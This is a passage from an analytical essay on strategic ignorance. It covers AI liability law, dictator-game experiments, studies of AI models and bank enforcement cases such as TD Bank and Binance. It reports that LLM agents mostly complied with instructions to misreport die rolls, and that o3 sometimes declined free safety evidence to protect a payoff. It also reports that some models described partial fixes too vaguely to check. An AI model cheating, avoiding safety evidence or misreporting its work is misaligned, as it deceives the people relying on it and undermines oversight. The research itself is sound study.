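Negligence law also gives companies a reason to look, because a record of thorough testing is good evidence of reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. So once most companies scan for a danger, a company that does not is exposed to liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. Ramakrishnan adds that, under negligence law, a general counsel can tell a company's leaders that better testing offers some protection against ruinous damages.

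OpenAI used this kind of defence when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it over ChatGPT's conversations with him. In its answer, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also said his chat history showed ChatGPT directing him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer, sued over a model's dangerous behaviour, had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

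So a company that ends up in court would prefer to have looked for risks. It may still choose not to look beforehand, when it cannot know whether its model will pass. The Raines also used OpenAI's records against it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the Raines alleged the company had documented the themes of the conversations and could have flagged them for human review, but never stopped the conversations. A record protects a company that acted on what it found, but a company that found a danger and released the model anyway might have been better off with no record at all.

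Plaintiffs can also argue that a company was negligent because it failed to test. Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. But a plaintiff must also prove that more testing would have led the company to fix the model or hold it back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, argues that this will often be very hard. If the company did not test, there are no results to show what testing would have found.

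Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules on proving causation when a defendant was clearly negligent. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain decided not to try to rescue a crew member who had fallen overboard. The man had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was gone, and nobody could prove that a rescue attempt would have saved him. The appeals court still made the defendant pay full damages. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not escape liability by pointing out that nobody knows what a test it never ran would have shown. However, the captain knew that a man was missing, while a company that never looks for risks may not know that anyone is in danger.

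Ramakrishnan would also let plaintiffs take a case to a jury without further evidence of negligence when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself. His main purpose is to help victims who lack evidence and expert witnesses, but the rule would also give companies more reason to look for risks, because they would need their test results to prove care and victims would have less need of those results to prove fault. The rule would do less for someone attacked by a user who had asked the chatbot ordinary-looking questions, because the model might not have malfunctioned.

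### Strict liability and the problem of causation

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) defends strict liability. He thinks courts ask too little in negligence cases. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects them to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system. Like Shavell, he expects a company that pays for all the harm it causes to take every worthwhile precaution. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove what the company knew, so a worrying test result would not help to establish fault.

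Liability gives companies good reason to look for risks when the source of the harm is obvious. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and everyone can see which company's agent it was, that company will pay whether or not it tested the agent, so it would rather find the problem first.

In 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested strict liability as one possible remedy for companies' reluctance to document risks. Ramakrishnan now thinks it would help only partly at most. Even under strict liability, evidence that a company knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish these, but he thinks compensation alone may deter too little. In the 2024 essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil calls for punitive damages to be more widely available and more flexible. This would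 discourage companies from looking for risks if the damages depended on what a company knew, but not if they depended on the size of the risk.

Strict liability may be added to negligence instead of replacing it. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* pleads both. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable but leave negligence claims in place, so a company covered by the bill would still have to worry about what its records showed.

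Ramakrishnan's other objection is that strict liability makes evidence of causation more costly to the company, because a victim who can prove that the company's model caused the harm has proved most of what they need to win. This is why removing the penalty for having known was not enough to make the company look in the previous section's worked example.

Ramakrishnan thinks this could even affect how a company releases a model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can log how people use it. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run the model privately and the company has no logs of that use. After a cyberattack, victims would struggle to prove which model the attacker had used.

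Suppose, using invented numbers, that hosting a model carries a 1 percent chance of a $100 million attack, and that victims could trace such an attack to the model 80 percent of the time. Publishing the weights doubles the chance of an attack but cuts the chance of tracing it to 20 percent.

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1.0m | $2.0m |
| Expected payment under strict liability | $0.8m | $0.4m |
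| Expected payment under negligence, if only publishing is careless | $0 | $0.4m |

In Ramakrishnan's hypothetical example, strict liability makes publishing a model's weights cheaper for the company than hosting the model, even though publishing is more dangerous. Under negligence, publishing would cost more than hosting, but only if courts considered hosting careful and publishing careless. If they considered both careless, the company would pay the same as under strict liability. Developers have other reasons to publish weights or keep them private, but the same logic applies to a company that hosts its model and deletes the logs.

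Even when developers are strictly liable, other firms' liability can still depend on what they know. Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill Weil helped design, covers AI conduct that would be a tort if a human did it. The developer would pay if neither the user nor a company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. A company that studies how its adapted model fails may find misconduct easier to foresee, and so may take on liability that would otherwise fall on the developer.

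### Larger harms and lost customers

A company that does not look for problems may lose customers later, because a problem it misses can grow. This is a good reason to investigate faults that affect many paying users, who will complain anyway. But as Weil points out, people who are not customers cannot take their business elsewhere. A stranger injured by a chatbot user is one example. Concern for reputation can also discourage looking, as the previous section explained.

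The threat of a larger harm also stops working once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m |
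| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m |

The last column follows from Ramakrishnan's figures, since the company can lose no more than its $5 billion. It would choose the basic programme, even though the advanced one would reduce expected harm to society by another $1 billion for an extra $40 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company a better incentive, because stronger precautions may protect it from liability altogether. This is true of the advanced programme, because if it satisfied the court, the company would pay only $50 million, compared with $60 million for the basic one. But the comprehensive programme costs $200 million, so it would not be worth buying for the company even if a court required it.

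A company will not pay for a test that costs more than it could save the company, no matter how much it might save everyone else. Ramakrishnan thinks extra damages for failing to investigate are worth considering, but he would rather require developers to investigate in advance and have independent parties check that they do.

### Making ignorance itself the wrong

Two other proposals would treat a failure to find out as wrongful in itself. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* calculates its score for how readily a firm could establish a fact as follows:

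score = (1 − ε) / (1 + t/τ)

Here t is the time or other resources a check takes, τ is a reference time suited to the matter, and ε is the check's total error rate. The firm's score for a fact is the score of its best available check. If a bank can search its records for a sanctioned customer in ten seconds with an error rate of 1 percent, and the reference time is one day, the score is about 0.99. Under the paper's test, that is close enough to 1 for a refusal to search to count as evidence of willful blindness.

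The paper sets a separate threshold for constructive knowledge, which can apply to a firm that never built the tool. Its example is a bank that has the data and staff to build a modern fraud detector but keeps an outdated one to save money. This threshold covers some cases that the willful blindness test does not.

The formula is better suited to exact questions than to most AI risk signals. Suppose the chatbot company's scan takes an hour and finds 60 percent of dangerous conversations, and reviewers judge 95 percent of the flags correctly. With the same reference time, the score is about 0.55 (0.96 × 0.6 × 0.95). The company could refuse to run a scan that would find most of the dangerous conversations, and the score would still be well below the near-perfect one that the paper associates with willful blindness. Whether the company had constructive knowledge would depend on the threshold,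 which the paper leaves to future research. The paper tests the method only in a toy simulation with 62 invented documents.

A high score also means only that a fact was easy to check. Under *Global-Tech*, the defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable. In the paper's examples, that suspicion comes from something other than the score, such as a regulator's warning about sanctions evasion or an anomaly a data scientist notices in a drug trial. If nobody had such a suspicion, failing to run an easy check looks more like negligence than willful blindness.

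*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* argues that developers become fiduciaries when they design an assistant that invites users to rely on it over time, whether or not they suspect a risk. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has undertaken to use their judgment in someone else's interest. A companion app invites this kind of reliance, and so can a general-purpose assistant that someone uses for months and trusts with personal information. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not release the developer from the role.

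A fiduciary's duty of care includes a duty to gather the information needed for good judgment. On this view, a developer fails its users if it could detect a growing pattern of harm but does not, even if it could not have prevented the harm. The argument is strongest for the gradual harms described earlier, because users may not notice them in their own conversations but the developer can see them across many conversations.

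A developer might try to avoid the duty by building a system it cannot monitor and citing privacy as the reason. The paper treats this as acceptable if privacy was the real reason, but not if the developer wanted to avoid knowing about risks. According to the paper, documented procedures should open those reasons to review. A review may catch a careless company, but a company that expects one can make sure its files mention only privacy.

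A breach of the fiduciary duty does not require harm, so a regulator could in principle penalise it at any time, as with the inspections Arlen and Kraakman suggest. But the paper proposes standards for how companies should organise themselves, not a legal remedy for individuals. It also leaves aside models that users run on their own computers, so it does not address the incentive to publish weights.

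Developers also owe the duty to users, not to the people those users might hurt. The paper's duty of loyalty forbids a developer to put third parties' interests ahead of users' interests. Under the paper's account, developers may still change their systems to prevent abuse or protect others, but a duty to search conversations for plans to attack a stranger would need some other basis.

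## Experiments on people and AI models that can choose not to know

According to the economic and legal arguments, choosing not to know is a financial calculation. Laboratory experiments can test whether people avoid information even when nobody could sue or fine them for having it. Most of these experiments use versions of one simple game from 2007. Researchers have recently run related tests on people who work with AI systems and on AI models.

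### The hidden-payoff game

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang introduced the game. One participant, the dictator, chooses option A or option B, which sets the earnings of both the dictator and a second participant, the receiver, who has no say. A always pays the dictator a dollar more than B. The receiver earns more from A if the two players' interests coincide and more from B if they conflict.

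| Option | Dictator gets | Receiver gets if interests conflict | Receiver gets if interests coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the baseline version, the players' interests conflict and everyone knows it. In the hidden version, their interests are equally likely to conflict or align, and the dictator can click a button for free to find out which before choosing.

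In the baseline, 74 percent of dictators gave up a dollar so that the receiver would get $5, according to figures from the original experiment reproduced in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009). When the payoffs were hidden and interests conflicted, only 37 percent did. Three quarters of the dictators who clicked and saw the conflict chose the fair option, while everyone who had not clicked took the $6. Across the whole hidden version, 44 percent of participants never looked, according to *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review by Grossman and Hua (2025).

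A dictator who looks can always make sure that the receiver gets $5. One who does not look still has a fairly good excuse, because each option gives the receiver $3 on average, so taking the $6 seems to cost the receiver nothing. The harm comes from the choice not to look, which is easy to miss. The chatbot company can make a similar excuse, since any given user whose conversations it has not scanned is almost certainly harmless.

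Larson and Capra suspected that some people had not clicked because clicking took effort, delayed their payment or felt like a more serious act than doing nothing. They ran the game on paper with 54 students at Emory University. Each dictator had to open one of two folders, one that revealed the receiver's payoffs and one that did not, and the experimenters could not tell who had opened which. Even so, 53 percent chose the folder that hid the payoffs, and all of them took the $6. One receiver, asked why a dictator might choose ignorance, suggested "to remain blind to what they are doing to the other person". When interests conflicted, fair choices fell from 78 percent in the baseline to 22 percent. All these percentages are rough because only half of the students were dictators.

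The result has held up well since. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments with 6,531 participants. On average, 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. The share who stayed ignorant varied widely, from 16 to 73 percent in 14 published studies that Grossman and Hua compared.

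### Excuse or inattention

Some of the people who don't click are probably distracted or confused. Linh Vu, who led the meta-analysis, describes a test of whether this is the only reason in an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists. People who chose to learn the receiver's payoffs were 7 percentage points more likely to choose fairly than people who knew the payoffs from the start. This suggests that distraction isn't the only reason, because if it were, those who clicked would be no more generous than other participants.

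Selfishness among the people who did not click could explain that gap, but not the fall in fair choices from 55 percent to 39 percent, because selfish people take the $6 whether or not they know the payoffs. About 60 percent of participants click, and about 62 percent of those choose fairly, which accounts for 37 of the 39 points. If they would choose the same way in the transparent version, the other 18 of its 55 points must come from people who would not have clicked. By this rough estimate, about 45 percent of those who stay ignorant would have shared fairly if told the payoffs.

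The estimate combines averages from different experiments and assumes that clicking does not itself make people more generous. If it is roughly right, many people who avoid information would act well if they were given it. For example, engineers who never ask for a scan of users' conversations might still insist on calling the police if a colleague showed them the results.

Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele (2017) propose that people who are willing to share may avoid finding out whether sharing would help in order to protect their self-image. In their account, people judge their own character from their choices, much as an outsider would. Someone who takes the $6 knowing that the receiver will get $1 learns something unpleasant about themselves, but they can still believe they are fair if they take it without knowing. Grossman and Hua credit that study with identifying this motive,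 which earlier researchers had struggled to do.

Grossman and Hua describe two other results that fit the same explanation. Some participants stay ignorant even when they have to pay for it, which laziness cannot explain. Participants also readily look when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice. A strategically ignorant firm shows the same pattern in the free-scan test.

Self-image is only part of the explanation, because small changes to how the choice appears on screen can have large effects. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to choose explicitly whether to look, and fewer still when the game revealed the payoffs unless they declined. Ignorance may work less well as an excuse when people have to choose it openly. But defaults also affect people who are not paying attention, and Grossman and Hua think that inattention, limited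 memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable part of the ignorance in these games. Time pressure also increases it. Some studies, including one in Norway and some that involved donations, found no effect.

### Whether observers excuse ignorance

A company also has to consider how outsiders will judge it. Grossman and Hua interpret a 2014 experiment by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber as showing that ignorance can still protect people from blame. How much it protects them may depend on how observers assign responsibility.

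If jurors reason the same way, they will punish a company that knew of a danger more than one that avoided knowing, even where the law treats the two alike. The economic models represent this as an extra penalty for having known. But observers in a laboratory judge a stranger over a few dollars, and jurors in a case about a death may be much less forgiving of a company that had the data and never looked at it.

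The prospect of being watched can also change whether people seek information. Grossman and Hua describe experiments in which third parties who might inform or punish the dictator affected how many people stayed ignorant, even when exposure was uncertain. In another experiment, some participants tried to avoid the information although a third party could still give it to them.

### Avoiding explanations of an AI's decisions

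A lending experiment, Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), comes closer to the situation of a firm that uses AI. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender that was making real $10,000 loans. An AI had rated one unemployed borrower as low risk and another as high risk. Participants could look at the ratings, and many could also ask how the AI had produced them. Some earned a bonus that depended on repayment, while others had no stake in it. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), was for 2,500 participants.

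In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 percent of participants chose to see borrowers' risk ratings, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than those with no stake to look at the ratings, but also more likely to skip the explanation, especially if they had heard that it might involve race and gender. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they skipped it about 10 percentage points more often than participants with no stake. That difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender.

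The information they avoided could have changed their decisions. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its profit-maximising recommendation. The bonus therefore made people keener on the AI's profitable recommendations and less keen on explanations that might have led them to give up some profit. A company that scans conversations for payment fraud but not for violence is similarly selective.

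The bonus explains only a small part of the avoidance. More than half of the participants skipped the explanation, and the bonus had an effect of about 10 points in the condition where fairness was most prominent. Chan's second experiment suggests another reason. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment was why an AI had labelled a loan high risk. They were then told that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason for the label, the label was probably wrong. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 percent. It increased only when they were guided through the reasoning, in which case it rose by 23.7 percent.

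These people failed to see what they would learn from the explanation, and had no unfairness to avoid knowing about or selfish choice to excuse. A firm's staff could likewise skip a useful check because they don't see what they would learn from it. Explaining clearly what the check can reveal would help them more than a penalty for not looking.

### Delegating through vague goals

People can also avoid knowing exactly how someone else will get them what they want. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die. Participants saw ten rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more if their rolls were overstated. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others left the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

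| Who reports, and how the participant instructs the machine | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reports the rolls | 95% |
| The machine follows explicit rules for what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| The machine learns from an example dataset that the participant picks | About 50% |
| The machine follows a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

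A participant who writes an explicit rule has to spell out the lie, while one who turns the dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect because only one of the dial's seven positions, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured dishonesty by the numbers reported.

A second version of the experiment let participants choose whether to delegate at all. Köbis and colleagues expected more of them to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method of instruction they had. People used the deniability that a vague goal gave them, but they did not delegate more often to get it.

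The participants had seen the die, so they were not ignorant in the strict sense, but they avoided specifying the dishonest act. A manager could do something similar by telling a safety team to minimise false alarms without telling it to miss dangerous users. The team might then raise the classifier's threshold until it flags almost nobody.

In a company, the people who receive such instructions may object. Köbis and colleagues also tested this, by having participants write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. They found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But about half of the human agents refused to carry out instructions to cheat fully, even though obeying would have earned them more. Compliance among the machine agents was 98 percent for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 79 percent for Llama 3.3. Adding an explicit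 ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction reduced compliance more than a general reminder about honesty did. All four models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. If they don't, a firm that hands its safety work to AI agents could lose employees who would have refused to ignore risks.

### AI models that can inspect safety evidence

A firm that lets an AI agent decide when to release or change a system also relies on the agent to look for problems. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether four models would do so, using a benchmark called SAFE. Each model played a professional who had to decide whether to deploy an AI system, such as an assistant for emergency triage. The model could inspect safety evidence first or deploy at once. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned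 nothing.

Tafveez built 900 environments by combining five fields of work, three probabilities of a problem, four levels of severity, five costs of inspection and three ways of presenting the evidence. Each model faced every environment five times. When the prompt offered a named report directly, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3 percent, GPT-5.5 in 68.4 percent and o3 in 48.3 percent.

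The severity of the possible problem affected inspection rates most. For example, o3 inspected 15 percent of the time when the problem would be negligible and 89 percent when it would be severe. The probability of a problem had a much smaller effect. Raising it from 10 to 70 percent increased inspection by 21 percentage points for Sonnet, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 13 for o3, while Opus nearly always inspected.

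Tafveez used 50 scenarios to find out why the models skipped the evidence, varying the cost of looking and the consequences of finding a problem. In some, a model that found a problem had to fix it before deployment. In others, it also learned that this might delay or cancel the project.

| Condition | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to look, no duty to fix | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
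| Free to look, duty to fix, possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| 60 points to look, no duty to fix | 72% | 32% | 33% | 18% |

Charging 60 points for an inspection made every model inspect much less often. Much of this drop looks like a sensible way to save points. An inspection saves 150 points if it finds a problem and leads the model to cancel a launch that would have failed. When the chance of a problem is 10 percent, an inspection is worth at most 15 points on average, far less than the 60 it costs. At 40 percent, it is worth at most 60 points, so the model would at best break even.

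A model practicing strategic ignorance should turn down even free evidence when a discovery would oblige it to act. Opus and GPT-5.5 accepted the free evidence every time despite the duty to act and the threat of cancellation, and Sonnet nearly always did. The duty by itself deterred the models very little. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the mention of delay or cancellation, o3's inspection rate rose from 40 to 86 percent and Sonnet's from 90 to 96 percent.

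In some cases the duty even made the models inspect more often. When inspection cost 60 points, adding a duty to fix problems, with possible cancellation, raised GPT-5.5's inspection rate from 33 to 55 percent and Opus's from 72 to 96 percent. Tafveez suggests that the language of obligation may make inspection seem like standard procedure, though the experiment did not isolate that explanation.

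o3 is harder to clear. Suppose the records have a 40 percent chance of revealing a minor problem that would not make the launch fail, but that would cancel the project once found. A model that does not look expects 100 points, and one that looks expects 60. Refusing free evidence then protects the payoff, just as refusing a free scan protects a company from liability. Tafveez separates this threat to the payoff from the duty created by knowing, and the distinction is useful for understanding the models. For companies it matters less, because a duty to report or fix something deters them largely through what it costs. By the free-scan test, o3 behaved strategically in many of these scenarios and the other three models rarely or never did. The rates are not estimates of how often this would happen elsewhere, because Tafveez deliberately included scenarios in which the models had been reluctant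 to look.

The models' own explanations are weaker evidence. When models explained why they skipped information, they never presented ignorance as an advantage and nearly always weighed costs against benefits. But models don't always mention what changed their decisions. When Tafveez revisited cases in which a model had skipped a set of loose background records and offered it a named report instead, between 48 and 80 percent of the decisions changed, depending on the model. Only 20 to 68 percent of the new explanations mentioned the report. A firm could influence how often its agents look for problems just by changing how it presents the evidence, much as the default settings influenced people in the human game.

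Models may also lack the motive that seems to drive people to avoid knowing, which is to protect their self-image. In *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, Hua (2026) has a language model play the hidden-payoff game to test whether the same pattern can arise without a self-image.

Once the models had looked, they mostly acted well. Both Claude models halted every deployment with a problem serious enough to require it, while GPT-5.5 halted 93.8 percent of them and o3 halted 88 percent. Opus halted a smaller share of all the deployments it inspected than o3 did, 53 percent against 70.6 percent, because it inspected almost everything, including many cases with nothing serious to find, while o3 looked mainly when the danger was great. When the models chose a partial fix instead of halting, they often described it too vaguely for anyone to check. GPT-5.5 did so in 91 percent of these cases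 and o3 in 94 percent, though Tafveez treats these labels as approximate.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released new models, which may behave differently. The test was also easier than real work in one way, because each prompt told the model that evidence was available and what it would cost. An agent running a company's systems would often have to notice on its own that it was missing evidence.

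### What changes inside a firm

The dictators in these games play anonymously, usually once, for a few dollars. Many of them avoid information even though they face no lawsuit, so a company's staff might do the same without a lawyer's advice. But we cannot use the 40 percent average to estimate how many companies avoid knowing about risks, because a company may have millions of dollars of liability at stake, as in the earlier worked example, and many people are involved in the decision.

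Lawyers could push that decision either way. If they write a memo on whether to run a scan, the company has to choose openly, and people in Grossman's experiment remained ignorant less often when they had to actively choose ignorance. The lawyers may also warn that courts can treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge. But their memo can give managers a more respectable excuse than dictators in these experiments have, because managers can tell themselves they were only following legal advice.

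Hierarchy probably makes it easier for people at the top to avoid knowing. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants tended to choose agents who would give away the least money on their behalf. An executive could likewise appoint a head of safety who rarely brings bad news, and then never have to refuse a particular report. But delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. As the paper's title indicates, people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game about a danger that the whole group shared.

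A large company also employs people whose job is to look for risks. A safety engineer can run a test without being asked and send the results to a manager who would never have requested them, while a dictator in the experiment has no colleague who might click the button for them. If many people who avoid information would act on it once they had it, one persistent engineer could change the company's decisions, provided that the company lets the results reach someone with authority.

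A dictator in the experiments can stay ignorant with a single decision not to click, but a company has to keep deciding not to look. It receives complaints, press inquiries and reports from its own staff whether or not it scans anything, and each refusal to follow them up may leave a record. But the longer it goes without scanning, the more it has to fear from the first scan, which could reveal years of harm that it might have prevented.

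## Enforcement cases against banks and exchanges that did not monitor

American banks have faced versions of the chatbot company's decision for decades, and the law punishes them for failing to monitor. The Bank Secrecy Act, which required the cash reports in the *Bank of New England* case, also requires every bank to run a programme against money laundering. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the Act, set out the rules in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank. A bank needs internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent testing and continuing checks on its customers. It must also file a suspicious activity report on any transaction of $5,000 or more that it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" is suspicious, usually within 30 days of detecting the facts.

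The words "has reason to suspect" cover constructive knowledge, so a bank cannot escape the reporting duty by failing to notice suspicious activity it should have noticed. The duty to run a programme does not depend on knowledge, so a bank with an inadequate programme breaks the law even if nobody there learns of a suspicious transaction. For a civil penalty, FinCEN must show that the bank acted willfully, but reckless disregard or willful blindness is enough.

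The Act also makes monitoring safer for banks. Customers cannot sue a bank for reporting them, and the bank is not allowed to tell them about the report. But this protection does not cover past failures to report, and a bank that starts monitoring after years of neglect may discover old transactions that it should have reported.

### TD Bank

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, file inaccurate cash reports and launder money. It admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. FinCEN's order contains further findings, which the bank neither admitted nor denied.

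Like other large banks, TD Bank used software that compares transactions with a set of rules, called scenarios. A match generates an alert, and an analyst decides whether to investigate further or file a report. From about 2011, the bank left whole types of transaction out of this system, including most cheques, transfers between TD accounts, and domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House, a network that handles wage and bill payments. Between January 1, 2018 and April 12, 2024, the software did not examine 14.6 billion transactions, which made up 92 percent of the bank's total and were worth $18.3 trillion.

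The unexamined payments made up 92 percent of transactions by number but 74 percent by value, because the payments that the software did examine were about four times as large on average. The $18.3 trillion total includes low-risk payments, so it does not show how much crime the bank missed. According to FinCEN, the bank willfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions, a figure that can include only those discovered later.

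Staff knew about the gap. In 2012, employees proposed a scenario for monitoring domestic clearing-house payments, but an executive rejected it. Another employee raised the problem in 2019 and 2020. According to FinCEN, the bank told a regulator that it had not monitored these payments because it considered them low risk, but it later could not find any document analysing that risk.

Some of the bank's monitoring could catch almost nothing. The bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017. Three years later, it added Zelle to two monitoring scenarios written for wire transfers. These flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but Zelle limited them to $10,000 in any 30 days. In 2021, executives told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, that the bank was conducting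 "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

The main cause was a budget rule called the "flat cost paradigm", under which senior executives expected every department's costs to stay flat from year to year. The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26 percent over that period. The two executives in charge of that work cited staying within the rule as an achievement in their self-assessments. The bank removed at least nine monitoring scenarios, and nearly all its changes to the others reduced the number of alerts and so the cost of reviewing them. FinCEN quotes managers who described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

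Employees joked about the results. When one of them asked in 2021 what criminals thought of the bank, a colleague answered, "Easy target". Da Ying Sze, who ran a laundering network, moved about $470 million through the bank, much of it in cash he carried into branches. He gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. When an employee who saw the network buy over $1 million in bank cheques with cash in one day asked, "How is that not money laundering", a colleague in the back office replied, "oh it 100% is".

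Several branch employees did report Sze's network internally. The team that received these reports was understaffed, and in August 2020 a manager let it tell branches to stop reporting customers they had already flagged, unless the activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. Some branch employees concluded that the bank had decided to accept the risk. In 2011, the bank had also switched off the scenarios in its monitoring software that covered large cash deposits by businesses. It intended to adjust and restore them, but left them off until late 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice calculated that one of these scenarios would have produced 271 alerts on business accounts that Sze's network controlled, and another 161 on the main account of a supposed jewellery business that deposited $122 million in cash.

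In 2019, the bank's analysts found that people were depositing money in American accounts and withdrawing it from cash machines in Colombia, and recommended tighter checks. The bank dropped the proposal because it would have required more staff and harmed the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

There is much less evidence that anyone feared what monitoring would reveal. The closest examples come from FinCEN's order. The officer responsible for compliance had staff delete a suggestion to "dig deeper for more individuals" from a briefing on the accounts used to move money abroad. Then, in August 2023, tests of replacement software showed managers how much the old system had missed. Executives saw at least four presentations on the difference by February 2024 and did not tell the bank's regulators, though by then they were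 keeping quiet about a gap they already knew about.

The free-scan test suggests that TD Bank may have been doing more than saving money. Running a scenario over data the bank already held may have cost little, but the bank had to pay people to review the alerts. In 2020, according to FinCEN, it abandoned a plan to add Zelle to existing terrorist-financing scenarios because they would have generated too many alerts. It also refused to add countries to its high-risk scenarios for the same reason. A bank that thinks this way might turn down even a free scan, because it would have to follow up whatever the scan found. If so, TD Bank was avoiding information because of the duties it would bring, which is strategic ignorance, even if the bank minded the expense of those duties more than the blame. An AI company makes a similar choice when it raises its classifier's threshold because its reviewers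 cannot keep up.

The bank agreed to pay a $1.43 billion fine and forfeit $452 million, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Including its settlements with FinCEN, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, it paid $3.1 billion (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), more than its 2023 net income of about $2.3 billion. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), prosecutors limited the discount on the fine to 20 percent, partly because the bank had not told them about the monitoring gap during the investigation. The OCC's order also capped the bank's assets at their September 2024 level, so the bank cannot grow until it satisfies the regulator (NYU Compliance & Enforcement). This outcome is harsher than Coffee's account of corporate fines would suggest. But it came after more than a decade of savings, and an executive in 2012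 could reasonably have expected to leave the bank before any penalty came.

### Binance

Binance, which runs the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023. Its main platform had served more than a million American customers, so it had to register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), Binance never registered that platform and filed no suspicious activity reports between July 2017 and July 2023. FinCEN identified well over 100,000 transactions that Binance should have reported, some connected with ransomware, terrorist financing and child sexual abuse material. Binance admitted only the facts in its plea agreement, so many of the details below are FinCEN's findings.

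Binance avoided learning who many of its customers were. Until August 2021, anyone could open an account with only an email address and withdraw just under two bitcoin a day, which was at times worth more than $130,000. In 2019, a contractor warned Binance that it could not screen customers effectively without at least their names. One criminal service, BestMixer, moved more than $40 million through such accounts, largely by splitting it into transactions of 1.9 to 2 bitcoin. Binance estimated that it had four times as many unverified American users as verified ones.

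The company's independent test of its programme was just as selective. The testers examined 31 accounts on an exchange that handled trillions of dollars in trades. They left out every customer who had not been through identity checks and tested no transactions.

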